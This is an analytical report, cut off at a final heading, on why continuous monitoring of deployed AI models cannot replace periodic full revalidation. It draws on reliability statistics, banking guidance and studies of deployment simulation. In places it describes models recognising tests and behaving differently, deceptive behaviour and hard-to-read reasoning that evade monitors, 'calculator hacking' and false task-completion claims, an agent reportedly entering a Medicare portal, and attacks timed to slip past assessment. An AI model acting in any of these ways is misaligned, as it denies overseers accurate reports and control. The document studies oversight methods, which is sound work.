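# Why continuous monitoring of deployed AI cannot replace periodic full revalidation

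## What monitoring does and what revalidation does

Operational monitoring and full revalidation are two ways of checking an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is already in use. Monitoring records and checks what the system does in its real work, without setting it special tasks. A full revalidation is a planned re-examination of the whole system, including deliberate stress tests, that ends with a decision on whether the system may stay in use. Monitoring runs continuously alongside the work, while revalidation requires examiners, test material and usually some interruption. Operators therefore have a reason to keep monitoring and drop the scheduled revalidation. The United States made a similar change for most security clearance holders, replacing reinvestigations at fixed intervals with automated record checks ("continuous vetting").

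Consider an invented case. A military headquarters uses a language model, a program that produces text in answer to text, to summarise incoming reports for its staff. The model receives 2,000 requests a day, which makes 730,000 a year. The headquarters is hypothetical and so are its figures, but the two kinds of check would look roughly like this there:

| | Operational monitoring | Full revalidation |
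|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The reports that units really send | Test reports that examiners write for the purpose, some of them forged, garbled or contradictory, together with the monitoring records since the last examination |
| What the staff check | Errors in the recorded summaries, and shifts in error rates or response times | Whether the model still does its job, where it breaks down, what else it can do, and whether the monitoring itself works |
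| What decision comes out | Carry on, or raise an alarm about something that has already happened | Keep the model in use, restrict it, repair it or withdraw it |

The decisions that follow from monitoring and revalidation differ most when nobody finds a problem. Under monitoring alone, the model keeps running without anyone having to sign off on it. With a revalidation interval, the longest time allowed between two full revalidations, permission to operate expires unless someone produces evidence and renews it.

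### A precedent from banking

The clearest official description of a full examination comes from banking, where a "model" is a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, such as the likelihood that a borrower will default. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), which regulates American banks, wanted banks to validate every component of a model, from its inputs to its reports. Validators were generally to have no stake in the result and explicit authority to challenge the developers. Where it suited the model, they were to change inputs slightly to check for disproportionate changes in the output, and to try extreme values to find where the model became unstable. Banks were to redevelop a model if its results consistently fell outside the acceptable range. If a model had significant deficiencies, they were to withhold it or use it only under very tight constraints,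 and if the deficiencies were too severe to fix within the model's framework, they were to reject it.

The OCC expected a review of each model at least once a year, though the review could simply affirm earlier work. It also considered it good practice to put every model through the full validation process at some fixed interval. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter to the same text, lists ongoing monitoring as one element of validation, along with an assessment of the model's design and a comparison of its outputs with what actually happened.

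In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 text for banks. It dropped the annual review and let the timing and frequency of validation vary with a model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. The agencies cited industry comments and fifteen years of supervisory experience. They excluded generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) as too new and fast-changing. The 2011 text is still a useful description of what a thorough examination contains, but the change gives some support to the view that fixed intervals are wasteful.

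### Two meanings of "monitoring"

The vocabulary is looser in AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, defines monitoring as "any type of measurement" of a system after it has gone into at least partial operation, and names evaluation as an example. One of the report's six categories, security monitoring, covers measuring where a system is vulnerable to attack and misuse, which staff can hardly find out without attacking it themselves.

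By that definition, a full revalidation is itself a form of monitoring, so it makes no sense to ask whether monitoring can replace it. Rao and colleagues also call for repeated testing and validation after deployment, so their support for monitoring is not support for dropping the tests. The dispute is about passive observation, in which staff look at the work that comes in anyway, and this report uses "operational monitoring" in that narrower sense. Practitioners have noticed the ambiguity too. NIST's *New Report*, a summary page, lists how monitoring relates to auditing and how often to monitor among the open questions.

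### Traffic, capabilities and dispositions

The reach of passive observation depends on the operating traffic, meaning the requests and situations that a deployed system receives. At the headquarters, this traffic is whatever the units send, which in a quiet year is mostly routine reports. The operational profile is the mix of request types, with the share of each. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, described it as the specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. If 1,400 of the 2,000 daily requests concern supplies, the share of supply reports is 70 per cent.

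Musa and Ackerman measured reliability against the time a program spends running, and remarked that software which never runs never fails. The same is true of parts of a system. If no unit ever sends a report in a foreign language, the model cannot mistranslate one, so its clean record on translation is no evidence that it translates well. A clean record is a period of operation in which monitoring found no failure of the kind in question, but monitoring can miss failures that occur. Its detection sensitivity is the share of recorded failures that it recognises as failures. A summary that omits a casualty figure looks like any other in the log until somebody compares it with the original report. Rao and colleagues note that the correct answers for such comparisons often arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist. User complaints only partly fill the gap, because users are less likely to challenge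 a result that benefits them, as OCC observed of bank staff.

A capability is something a system can do, whether or not anyone asks for it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". This account separates having a capability (competence) from showing it (performance). The headquarters model may be able to write working attack code even though the staff only ask it for summaries. An ability like this, which current use does not bring out, is a latent capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses "latent" more broadly, for all capabilities, because examiners have to infer them from results across many tasks.

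A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. Much of the literature calls it a propensity, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) contrasts it with capability, or what a system can do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that may know how to teach someone to develop a biological weapon but refrain from doing so. The headquarters model might be disposed to omit reports that contradict the commander whenever a request mentions the commander's view. But a report could equally be missing from a summary because the model lost track of a long document. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* warns that propensity tests often mix up capability and disposition when the test situations vary in difficulty.

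Examiners look for capabilities by elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a system can do through prompting, tools, computing time or further training. At the headquarters, they might connect the model to a code editor and rewrite their instructions twenty times before concluding that it cannot write attack code. Even then the conclusion would be provisional, because tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

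One reason to doubt test results is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. The headquarters model might notice a made-up unit designation in a test report and summarize the report more carefully than usual. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes errors in both directions: a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

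How far this distorts results is unsettled. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared six models, training a simple classifier on each one's internal activations. In every model, the classifier separated test prompts from deployment prompts with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But an internal difference does not necessarily affect behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues (2026) found little effect on behaviour when reasoning models state that they are being tested.

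### The case for monitoring

Rao and colleagues argue that the controlled settings of pre-release tests cannot account for the variety of real use. The same input can also produce different outputs, so a model that passes a test item today may fail it tomorrow. The 730,000 requests a year at the headquarters give more chances to catch such variation than most test budgets could pay for. Rao and colleagues list invented facts, flattery of users' opinions and security exploits among the problems people have reported in deployed systems.

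*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. The example supports continued scrutiny, since the tests before release had missed the behaviour. It supports passive monitoring less clearly, because few people write to a chatbot in Morse code and an operator might wait years for such a request to appear in ordinary traffic.

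Test results also become outdated when the system changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as refining it for specific tasks or letting it use more computing power for each answer. If the headquarters connects its model to a new database or allows it more computing time, the staff may be using a system that no examiner has seen in that form. Monitoring at least covers the system currently in use.

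Monitoring also has the advantage of observing real requests. Bengio and colleagues find that models now more often distinguish test settings from deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Ordinary traffic contains no staged scenario for a model to detect. This advantage is limited because a model may also behave differently when it is aware of being observed, a concern that Rao and colleagues take from the literature.

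These are good reasons not to rely on a single test before release. They are much weaker reasons against repeated tests, because an outdated result is at least as much a reason to test again as it is to add a monitor.

### The argument against replacement

The argument that monitoring cannot take the place of periodic full revalidation has six premises.

1. Operational monitoring captures only behaviour that the operating traffic calls forth.
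2. Some failures are so rare that a long clean record is compatible with a failure rate the operator would not accept.
3. A system can have latent capabilities, which its current use gives it no occasion to show.
4. A system can have dispositions that depend on conditions which the traffic seldom or never contains.
5. Deliberate tests can bring a useful share of these failures, capabilities and dispositions to light.
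6. The results of such tests lose value with time, because the system, its use and the methods of elicitation all change.

If all six hold, an operator who stops periodic revalidation loses information that is relevant to whether the system may stay in use and that monitoring does not provide.

Premise 1 follows almost directly from the definition of operational monitoring. Workshop participants in the NIST project raised a related worry about the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data happen to be available. The consequences of premise 1 are less certain, because recorded traffic might support predictions about failures that have not happened yet, and a reliable method of making such predictions would considerably weaken premise 2.

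Premises 3 and 4 depend on the system. A narrow program may have no unused abilities worth worrying about, but a general language model used for one narrow job probably has many. On conditions missing from the traffic, the OCC warned that in calm periods risk estimates can become too optimistic and the available data may not reflect conditions under stress. A headquarters with only peacetime records is in the same position, because the reports that come in on the day its summaries matter most will probably look unlike anything in the log.

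Premise 5 is the easiest to attack. Musa and Ackerman pointed out that any non-trivial program has far more possible inputs than anyone could test, and that an input that works may differ by a single bit from one that fails. Evaluation awareness is a further problem, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in deployment, so a pass can mislead. If revalidation found nothing that monitoring misses, the gaps described in the first four premises would remain, but revalidation would not help close them, and the operator might as well save the expense.

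Premise 6 turns a case for one good examination into a case for repeated ones, but it does not set the interval between them. An operator could accept it and still hold that a change in the system or its use, rather than the date, should prompt the next examination.

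## What a clean operating record proves

Suppose the headquarters model has run for a year, and the staff have compared all 730,000 summaries with the original reports and found no serious omission. The model may be flawless, or it may fail on average once in every few hundred thousand requests and have avoided failure so far by chance. Which failure rates the staff can rule out depends mainly on the number of requests.

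### The bound

Let p be the probability that the model fails on any one request, so it handles that request correctly with probability 1 − p. If the outcomes are independent, meaning that one does not change the chances of another, the probability of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n.

To find the highest p that still fits a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value at which such a record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

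(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

With n = 730,000, the bound is about 1 failure in 243,000 requests. Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that if the true rate were higher than this, a year without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the bound, because calculating that probability would also require an estimate of how good the model was before the year began.

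The true failure rate may be far below this bound, or zero. But a model failing exactly at the bound would average three serious omissions a year, so after a year with none, staff still cannot rule out that rate at this level of confidence. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6 and the bound rises to about 1 in 159,000.

By the same formula, showing a failure rate below 1 in 10 million takes 30 million clean requests, or about 41 years at 2,000 a day. With a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, a hundred headquarters using the same model would still have about seven failures a year, though the standard may look excessive for a single headquarters, which would have one failure in roughly 14 years.

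A hundred headquarters could also pool their records and reach 30 million requests in about five months. Pooling is the best way to shorten the wait through observation alone, but it only works if the headquarters receive similar reports.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The derivation treats p as a constant, but an update to the model can change it. If the developer updates the model every three months, each version has a record of at most 182,500 requests, which supports a bound of only 1 in 61,000. Staff who combine the four quarters' records assume that no update made the model worse. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the same point about repairs in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A bad repair can reduce reliability by any amount, and they saw no way to become confident in a repair except to run the program for a long time without a failure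 arising from it.

It is also doubtful that failures are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of an autonomous vehicle that makes several mistakes in a row after a sudden change in driving conditions. A failure can also corrupt the software's internal state, which makes the next failure more likely.

At the headquarters, a hundred reports about the same battle might share an unusual format that the model can't read. If all requests came in batches of a hundred that succeeded or failed together, the 730,000 requests would amount to only 7,300 independent trials, and the bound would be about 1 in 2,400.

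The calculation also assumes that the staff see every failure and that next year's requests will resemble last year's, two assumptions discussed separately below.

### The papers of 1993

Two papers from 1993 apply this arithmetic to software on which lives depend. The first, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, covers systems such as flight controls. It uses a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running a single copy would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

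Finding and repairing faults does not solve the problem, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini illustrated this with test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A program with many such faults could fail quite often, even though a single user would almost certainly never encounter any particular one.

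Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in real use but can be tested quickly. Testers of such a system can gather evidence much faster than an operator who waits for real inputs. For a system with one input a day and tests that take a tenth of a second each, the expected wait fell to 1.32 years.

The headquarters model is more like this exception than like a flight control computer. With enough computing power, examiners could run 30 million test reports through it in far less than 41 years. The 41 years therefore limit what the staff can learn by waiting for real reports, and deliberate testing can partly overcome that limit.

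This is difficult because somebody has to judge 30 million summaries. Butler and Finelli noted that checking the answers often makes a test slower than real use. Looking back after almost twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts were now about other issues, such as whether the procedure that decides if an output is correct can be fully trusted.

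They also corrected a common misreading of their earlier paper, that it set a fixed limit on how reliable anyone can show software to be, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 each time a system has to act. They thought it absurd to apply one figure to every system. The reliability an operator can show depends on the system, the evidence available and the confidence required.

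### The reply from prior evidence

The 3/n bound takes no account of what the staff knew about the model before its first request. An operator might object that evidence about the model's design, its earlier tests and its predecessors should reduce the number of failure-free requests needed to support the same bound.

Bayesian statistics gives this objection a precise form. An assessor begins with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and updates it as the record grows. Littlewood and Strigini used this method in 1993, starting with an assessor who has no useful prior knowledge. After a period t₀ without failure, the probability of getting through a further period t is then

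t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After one clean year, such an assessor would give the headquarters model a 1 in 2 chance of staying clean for the next year and a 1 in 42 chance of staying clean for the next 41 years.

A stronger prior improves these figures. If the assessor's earlier evidence is worth nine additional clean years, t₀ becomes ten instead of one, and the chance of a clean second year rises to 10 in 11. But nine tenths of the evidence then comes from the prior and only one tenth from monitoring. In a more extreme example from Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but is willing to test for only a thousand has to believe in the million hours more or less from the start.

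Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical about where such a belief could come from. One possible source is the developer's history. If a development method has worked in all n earlier projects and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the expected probability that it works in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten projects give 11/12, which leaves a considerable chance, 1 in 12, that the eleventh system falls short. Even this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

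Researchers later tried to make the method less dependent on a detailed prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Zhao trace to a 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support. The result is the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

In the basic version, the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The operator wants to know whether the rate is below a less demanding limit b. The least favourable prior places the whole of θ exactly at ε and the remaining belief just above b. After n clean requests, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

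θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

For the headquarters model, b can be set at 1 in 10 million and ε at 1 in 100 million. An assessor who starts 90 per cent confident that the model meets the goal then needs about 8.3 million clean requests to reach 95 per cent confidence in the limit. That takes about 11 years, compared with 41 under the simple bound. An assessor who starts at 50 per cent needs about 45 years. One clean year raises the first assessor's confidence from 90 per cent to 90.6 per cent.

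The reply's mathematics is therefore sound, and prior evidence can shorten the wait considerably. But the reply is a much weaker argument for dropping revalidation, because the 90 per cent has to come from somewhere other than the operating record. The obvious sources are design reviews and deliberate tests, which an operator who relies on monitoring alone has stopped repeating.

The conservative method also gives some odd results when an assessor doubts that requests are independent. Salako and Zhao found that if the assessor's initial confidence is too low, a growing clean record will eventually reduce it. In some scenarios, a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a perfect one. To take an extreme case, if successes and failures come in very long runs, a model with a high failure rate can have a perfect record because its first run of failures has not started. A few isolated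 failures, each followed by a success, would be evidence against such runs.

A related paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), shows how an assessor can state these doubts as probabilities and still calculate a conservative bound. With some priors, however, no amount of failure-free running after a single failure will restore the required confidence, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025). This is true of particular cautious priors, not of Bayesian methods in general. With such a prior, an operator who discovers one overlooked failure may have to discard a conclusion that took years to reach.

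### Failures that the monitor loses

So far the staff have seen everything. In practice some requests never reach the log, and the monitor fails to recognise some of the failures that do. Let r be the share of requests that the system records and s the detection sensitivity. The staff learn of a failure only if the system records it and the monitor recognises it, so the probability that a given request produces a visible failure is p × r × s. A clean record limits this product to about 3/n, and the bound on the real failure rate becomes

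p ≈ 3/(n × r × s)

Suppose that the headquarters records half of its requests and recognises 60 per cent of the recorded failures. Both figures are invented but not extreme. The 730,000 requests then count as only 219,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 243,000 to 1 in 73,000. A model failing at that rate would fail ten times a year on average, and the staff would notice three of those failures. Showing a rate below 1 in 10 million would take 137 years instead of 41.

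Even with this correction, the estimate is too optimistic if failures are less likely than successes to be logged. For example, a model might crash on a very long document before the system writes a log entry. In that case, r should be the share of *failures* that the system records, which nobody can determine from the log.

Gaps in the record have ordinary causes. Rao and colleagues include fragmented logging among the barriers they collected, which happens when a system runs on many separate machines and no single log covers them all. When many AI agents are running, communication delays can make it impossible to capture all their states at one moment. Employees sometimes use AI services through personal accounts, which leaves the organisation with no log of that use. One workshop participant asked how to monitor a system in a secure environment cut off from outside networks, and a military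 headquarters might well keep its model in such an environment.

Recognition is probably the harder problem, because there are often no correct answers to compare with. Human reviewers may also be unable to keep up with a system's speed and complexity. User surveys are little help. Participants in the NIST workshops expected most people to ignore them and the replies to come mainly from dissatisfied users.

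The British Post Office, for example, recorded failures of its Horizon accounting software for years without recognising them. Horizon, in operation from 1999, produced false discrepancies that led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local post offices. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) points out that the organisation logged, audited and acted on the system's figures, but that the audit treated those figures as the truth. In the terms used here, r was high and s was close to zero, so a longer log would not have helped.

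Bajaj also classified 36 public incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and company accounts, and found that 53 per cent were silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. The figure is weak evidence about detection sensitivity. The sample is small, and incidents that a monitor catches within minutes seldom end up in court, which would inflate the share of silent failures. The sample also excludes failures that nobody ever discovered, which would lower that share. The collection does support the modest claim that serious failures can last for a long time while the usual measurements look normal.

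An operator could try to raise the sensitivity by having a second model check the first, but this helps less if both models find the same reports difficult. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A plausible explanation from Littlewood and Strigini is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. A checking model may therefore miss the omissions that the headquarters model is most likely to make.

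Rao and colleagues list deceptive behaviour as a barrier to security monitoring. If a model behaves well only when it expects scrutiny, monitoring's measured sensitivity to honest mistakes would be a poor guide to whether it catches the failures that matter most. One possible remedy is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Rao and colleagues cite research that found early promise in this, along with a warning that developers may have to accept weaker or more expensive models to keep the reasoning readable.

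That access may not last. OpenAI reportedly found in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. If so, s can fall from one model to the next while clean requests accumulate, and an operator who keeps using the old value of s will overestimate what the record proves.

Detection can also come late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reportedly entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. The case is direct evidence about operational monitoring only if the agent was deployed; if it was being trained or tested, the delay reflects how OpenAI supervised its own experiments. Without knowing which, we cannot count the case against the monitoring of deployed systems. Either way, a clean record in July would have been wrong, so a recent clean period deserves less weight than one that investigators have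 had time to examine.

All these corrections need a value for s, which staff cannot estimate from a clean record because the log looks the same whether the model never fails or the monitor misses every failure. They have to measure s separately, for instance by planting known failures and counting how many the monitor detects.

### When the traffic changes

The failure rate p is an average over the operational profile. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of the different request types and p₁, p₂ and so on their failure rates, then

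p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

A type of report that makes up a small share of the traffic contributes little to the average, so a clean record is weak evidence about it. Reports on chemical hazards might make up 0.1 per cent of the headquarters' traffic, or two a day. A clean year then contains 730 of them, and the bound on the failure rate for this type alone is 3/730, or about 1 in 243. If such reports rise to 40 per cent of the traffic in a crisis, 800 will arrive each day, and the clean year is compatible with about three failures a day among them.

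The following table repeats the calculation for other shares, assuming that the staff see every failure and the total stays at 2,000 requests a day.

| Share of the type before the crisis | Requests of this type in the clean year | Bound on its failure rate | Failures a day that still fit the record, at 40 per cent of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 73,000 | 1 in 24,300 | 0.03 |
| 1 per cent | 7,300 | 1 in 2,430 | 0.3 |
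| 0.1 per cent | 730 | 1 in 243 | 3.3 |
| None | 0 | None | Up to 800 |

The last row is the most important. If a crisis brings a type of report that the model has never received, the record places no limit on how often the model fails on it. Suppose the failure rate for the new type is 2 per cent. With 800 such reports a day, the model fails 16 times a day, even if its record was perfect up to the day before. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 125, almost 2,000 times the bound that the clean year seemed to justify. The staff calculated that bound correctly for one profile but applied it to another, and the model itself has not changed.

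Littlewood and Strigini described this limit for software in general. They wrote that when people speak of a program's reliability, they really mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from its results in another, because nobody could measure how much "stress" each environment placed on it. An engineer who loads a bridge beyond its expected traffic can infer that it will carry normal traffic safely. The same inference does not work for software, because its failures tend to depend on unusual combinations of events.

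Monitoring is still useful in this situation. With 800 new reports a day and a 2 per cent failure rate, the first failure should come after about 50 reports, or an hour and a half, and a monitor that detects every failure would raise the alarm then. With r = 0.5 and s = 0.6, the first *visible* failure would take about five hours on average, and the model would have failed three or four times by then. The staff might also notice the new type of report before anything goes wrong and send those reports to a human reader. Detecting a change in the traffic is often easier than detecting a wrong answer, because it does not require knowing the right answer.

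Whether an alarm that comes a few hours after a failure is good enough depends on how much harm the failure can do. An operator who can correct a bad summary the next morning may reasonably accept the delay, but one who acts on the summaries within minutes will already have made the decision. The alternative is to test the model on crisis reports beforehand. The operator would have to write these reports, because the ordinary traffic does not contain any.

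### When someone chooses the traffic

A crisis changes the mix of requests without regard to the model's weaknesses, whereas an adversary looks for them. Suppose a hostile force discovers a phrase that makes the model leave a report out of its summary. The phrase may be so unusual that it never appeared in 730,000 requests, but the adversary can now put it into every message it manages to insert. The average failure rate under the ordinary mix then no longer predicts how often the model will fail. The requests are no longer independent either, because the adversary can choose each message after seeing what happened to the last one.

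An adversary can also choose when to act. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) analyses an attacker who can interfere with a system's inputs, learns when an assessment has ended and does nothing until then. While the attacker waits, the assessor sees exactly what an unattacked system would produce, so no statistical test of those observations can reveal the attack.

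The damage afterwards has a simple lower limit. Let H be the number of uninspected tasks that follow approval, v the failure rate under attack and p₀ the failure rate without one. If the assessor approves an unattacked system with probability at least 1 − γ, the expected number of additional failures is at least

H × (v − p₀) × (1 − γ)

If the headquarters handles 2,000 requests on an uninspected day and an attack makes half of them fail, a 95 per cent chance of approval gives an expected 950 failures, assuming a normal failure rate near zero. A stricter test does not lower this figure if it still approves unattacked systems just as often.

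Singh simulated such attacks. One experiment used a banking agent, a language model with access to simulated accounts. The 48 pairs of runs shared the same assessment history, and all had received approval. With the attack on, the agent broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks. With the attack off, it did so in none of the 191 tasks that finished.

In a further experiment, the attacker, a language model, had only unreliable hints about when approval occurred. It still shifted its attacks towards the period after approval, and violations rose from 1.41 to 2.07 per run. This increase is less certain, because the interval around it includes zero when Singh assumes unfavourable values for the missing outcomes. The results come from a single author's simulations, and the banking agent used a fairly old, small model, but the mathematical argument does not depend on the simulations.

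Singh's result is an argument against relying on revalidation alone at least as much as against relying on monitoring. This attacker exploits systems that are fully revalidated and then left unchecked for a year. An operator would be wrong to switch off the monitor because the model has just passed revalidation, or to cancel revalidation because the log is clean.

Monitoring can limit an adversary if it continues and can stop the system. In Singh's scheme, the operator sets a tolerated failure rate. After each task, the monitor updates a score that measures how much better a range of higher failure rates would explain the results so far than the tolerated rate does. Once the score passes a threshold, the system shuts down for good. The number of failures above the tolerated level can then grow only roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of tasks. Over four times as many tasks,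 an attacker can cause about twice as many excess failures, whereas an unmonitored attacker could cause four times as many. The guarantee doesn't require the results to be independent, and it holds even if the attacker can see the score.

In 48 simulated attacked runs of 24 tasks each, this monitor reduced violations from 12 to 3.81 per run and shut the system down in 45 of the runs. It raised no false alarms in the 48 runs without an attack. Part of the reduction came from stopping early, since the average attacked run completed only about half its tasks. Violations per completed task fell from 0.5 to about 0.3.

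The scheme works only if the monitor receives trustworthy results for each task, so any weakness in recording or recognition also weakens the scheme. The shutdown must also be permanent, which a headquarters might find hard to accept in the middle of an attack. The system stops only after the score has built up, so the guarantee covers the total number of failures and offers little protection against an adversary who needs only one report to go missing.

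## Predicting failures from recorded traffic

So far the staff have used the operating traffic only to count failures, but they can also use recorded requests as test items. They can give a request to a new model before anyone relies on that model, or give it to the same model many times to see how often the answer is wrong. Methods built on this idea are the strongest argument for evidence from ordinary use, because they forecast failures that have not happened yet.

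### Replaying conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation means replaying recorded conversations with a different model to predict how it will behave in use. The main study comes from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cuts each one off after a user's message.
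2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, labels the replies. The share of bad replies in each category is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

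Headquarters staff considering an update could run the new version on last quarter's 182,500 reports and count the omissions in its summaries before any officer relies on them. They would get evidence about the new version without waiting for new reports.

Strictly speaking, a replay is not operational monitoring, because staff give the model a special task. An operator who runs replays regularly has kept one part of a full revalidation. Still, recorded traffic supplies the test items, so nobody has to think up scenarios. If replays revealed every failure that matters, the operator could reasonably drop the stress tests.

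Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2). They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hate speech, unsafe advice on self-harm, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. They left out business customers, OpenAI's programming agent and all conversations with attached files, so the misbehaviour rates describe only part of the traffic. Excluding attachments might have removed the most difficult conversations.

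The team filed its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed its final forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

One comparison was between the simulation and OpenAI's existing safety tests, which use real prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 comparable cases, the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases (92 per cent), and the selected prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent). Across all tracked categories with a change of that size, including those the selected prompts do not cover, the simulation was right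 84 per cent of the time.

Thirteen cases are not many, and only four of them concern GPT-5.4. Three of the six misses by the selected prompts concern extremist content, where these prompts drew no unsafe reply from any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the score would be 9 of 10 against 7 of 10 for the selected prompts.

The simulation also predicted some rates very well. GPT-5.2 had misreported what its tools did in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a rate of 198 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

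But a developer can also forecast without simulation by assuming that no rate will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this assumption in 11 of 20 categories and gave no overall gain (p = 0.66, where values below 0.05 usually count as evidence of a real difference). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, so a developer cannot limit the simulation to those categories.

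The simulation gave better estimates of the rate than the selected prompts did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The team corrected an error in this comparison after seeing the outcomes, and it does not treat the result as confirmatory. Neither comparison was statistically significant with the forecasts filed before release.

The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but GPT-5.4 produced 35.2, about 21 times as many. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a better prediction. A developer willing to accept 10 cases per 100,000 would have approved the model based on the simulation, then found more than three times that limit.

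To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the rates seen in real use. This one did not, and the mismatch explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team says it has since addressed the main suspected cause, a difference in the software that generates the replies, but only another round of forecasts can show whether the fix worked.

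The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a shorter track record. Applied in retrospect, it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, when the behaviour first appeared, but this is a single success with a fairly common behaviour. The audit found nothing new in roughly 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, so the team could rule out new types of misbehaviour more frequent than about 1 in 35,000. The 3/n bound for a sample of that size would be 1 in 233,000. The team's limit is weaker because the team required a type to appear ten times before counting on the audit to notice it, and allowed for up to ten unknown types. The team still had to assume that the audit never misses a type that appears ten times. At the headquarters, a fault that occurs in 1 in 35,000 summaries would affect 21 summaries a year.

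The grader is a further source of uncertainty. It labels the replies both before and after release, so any failure it cannot recognise is missing from both rates, and the forecast still looks accurate. Agreement between the two rates is evidence that the simulation resembles real use, but it does not show what share of failures the grader detects. Williams and colleagues add that finding deceptive behaviour often depends on being able to read the model's reasoning.

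### Requests that do not look like tests

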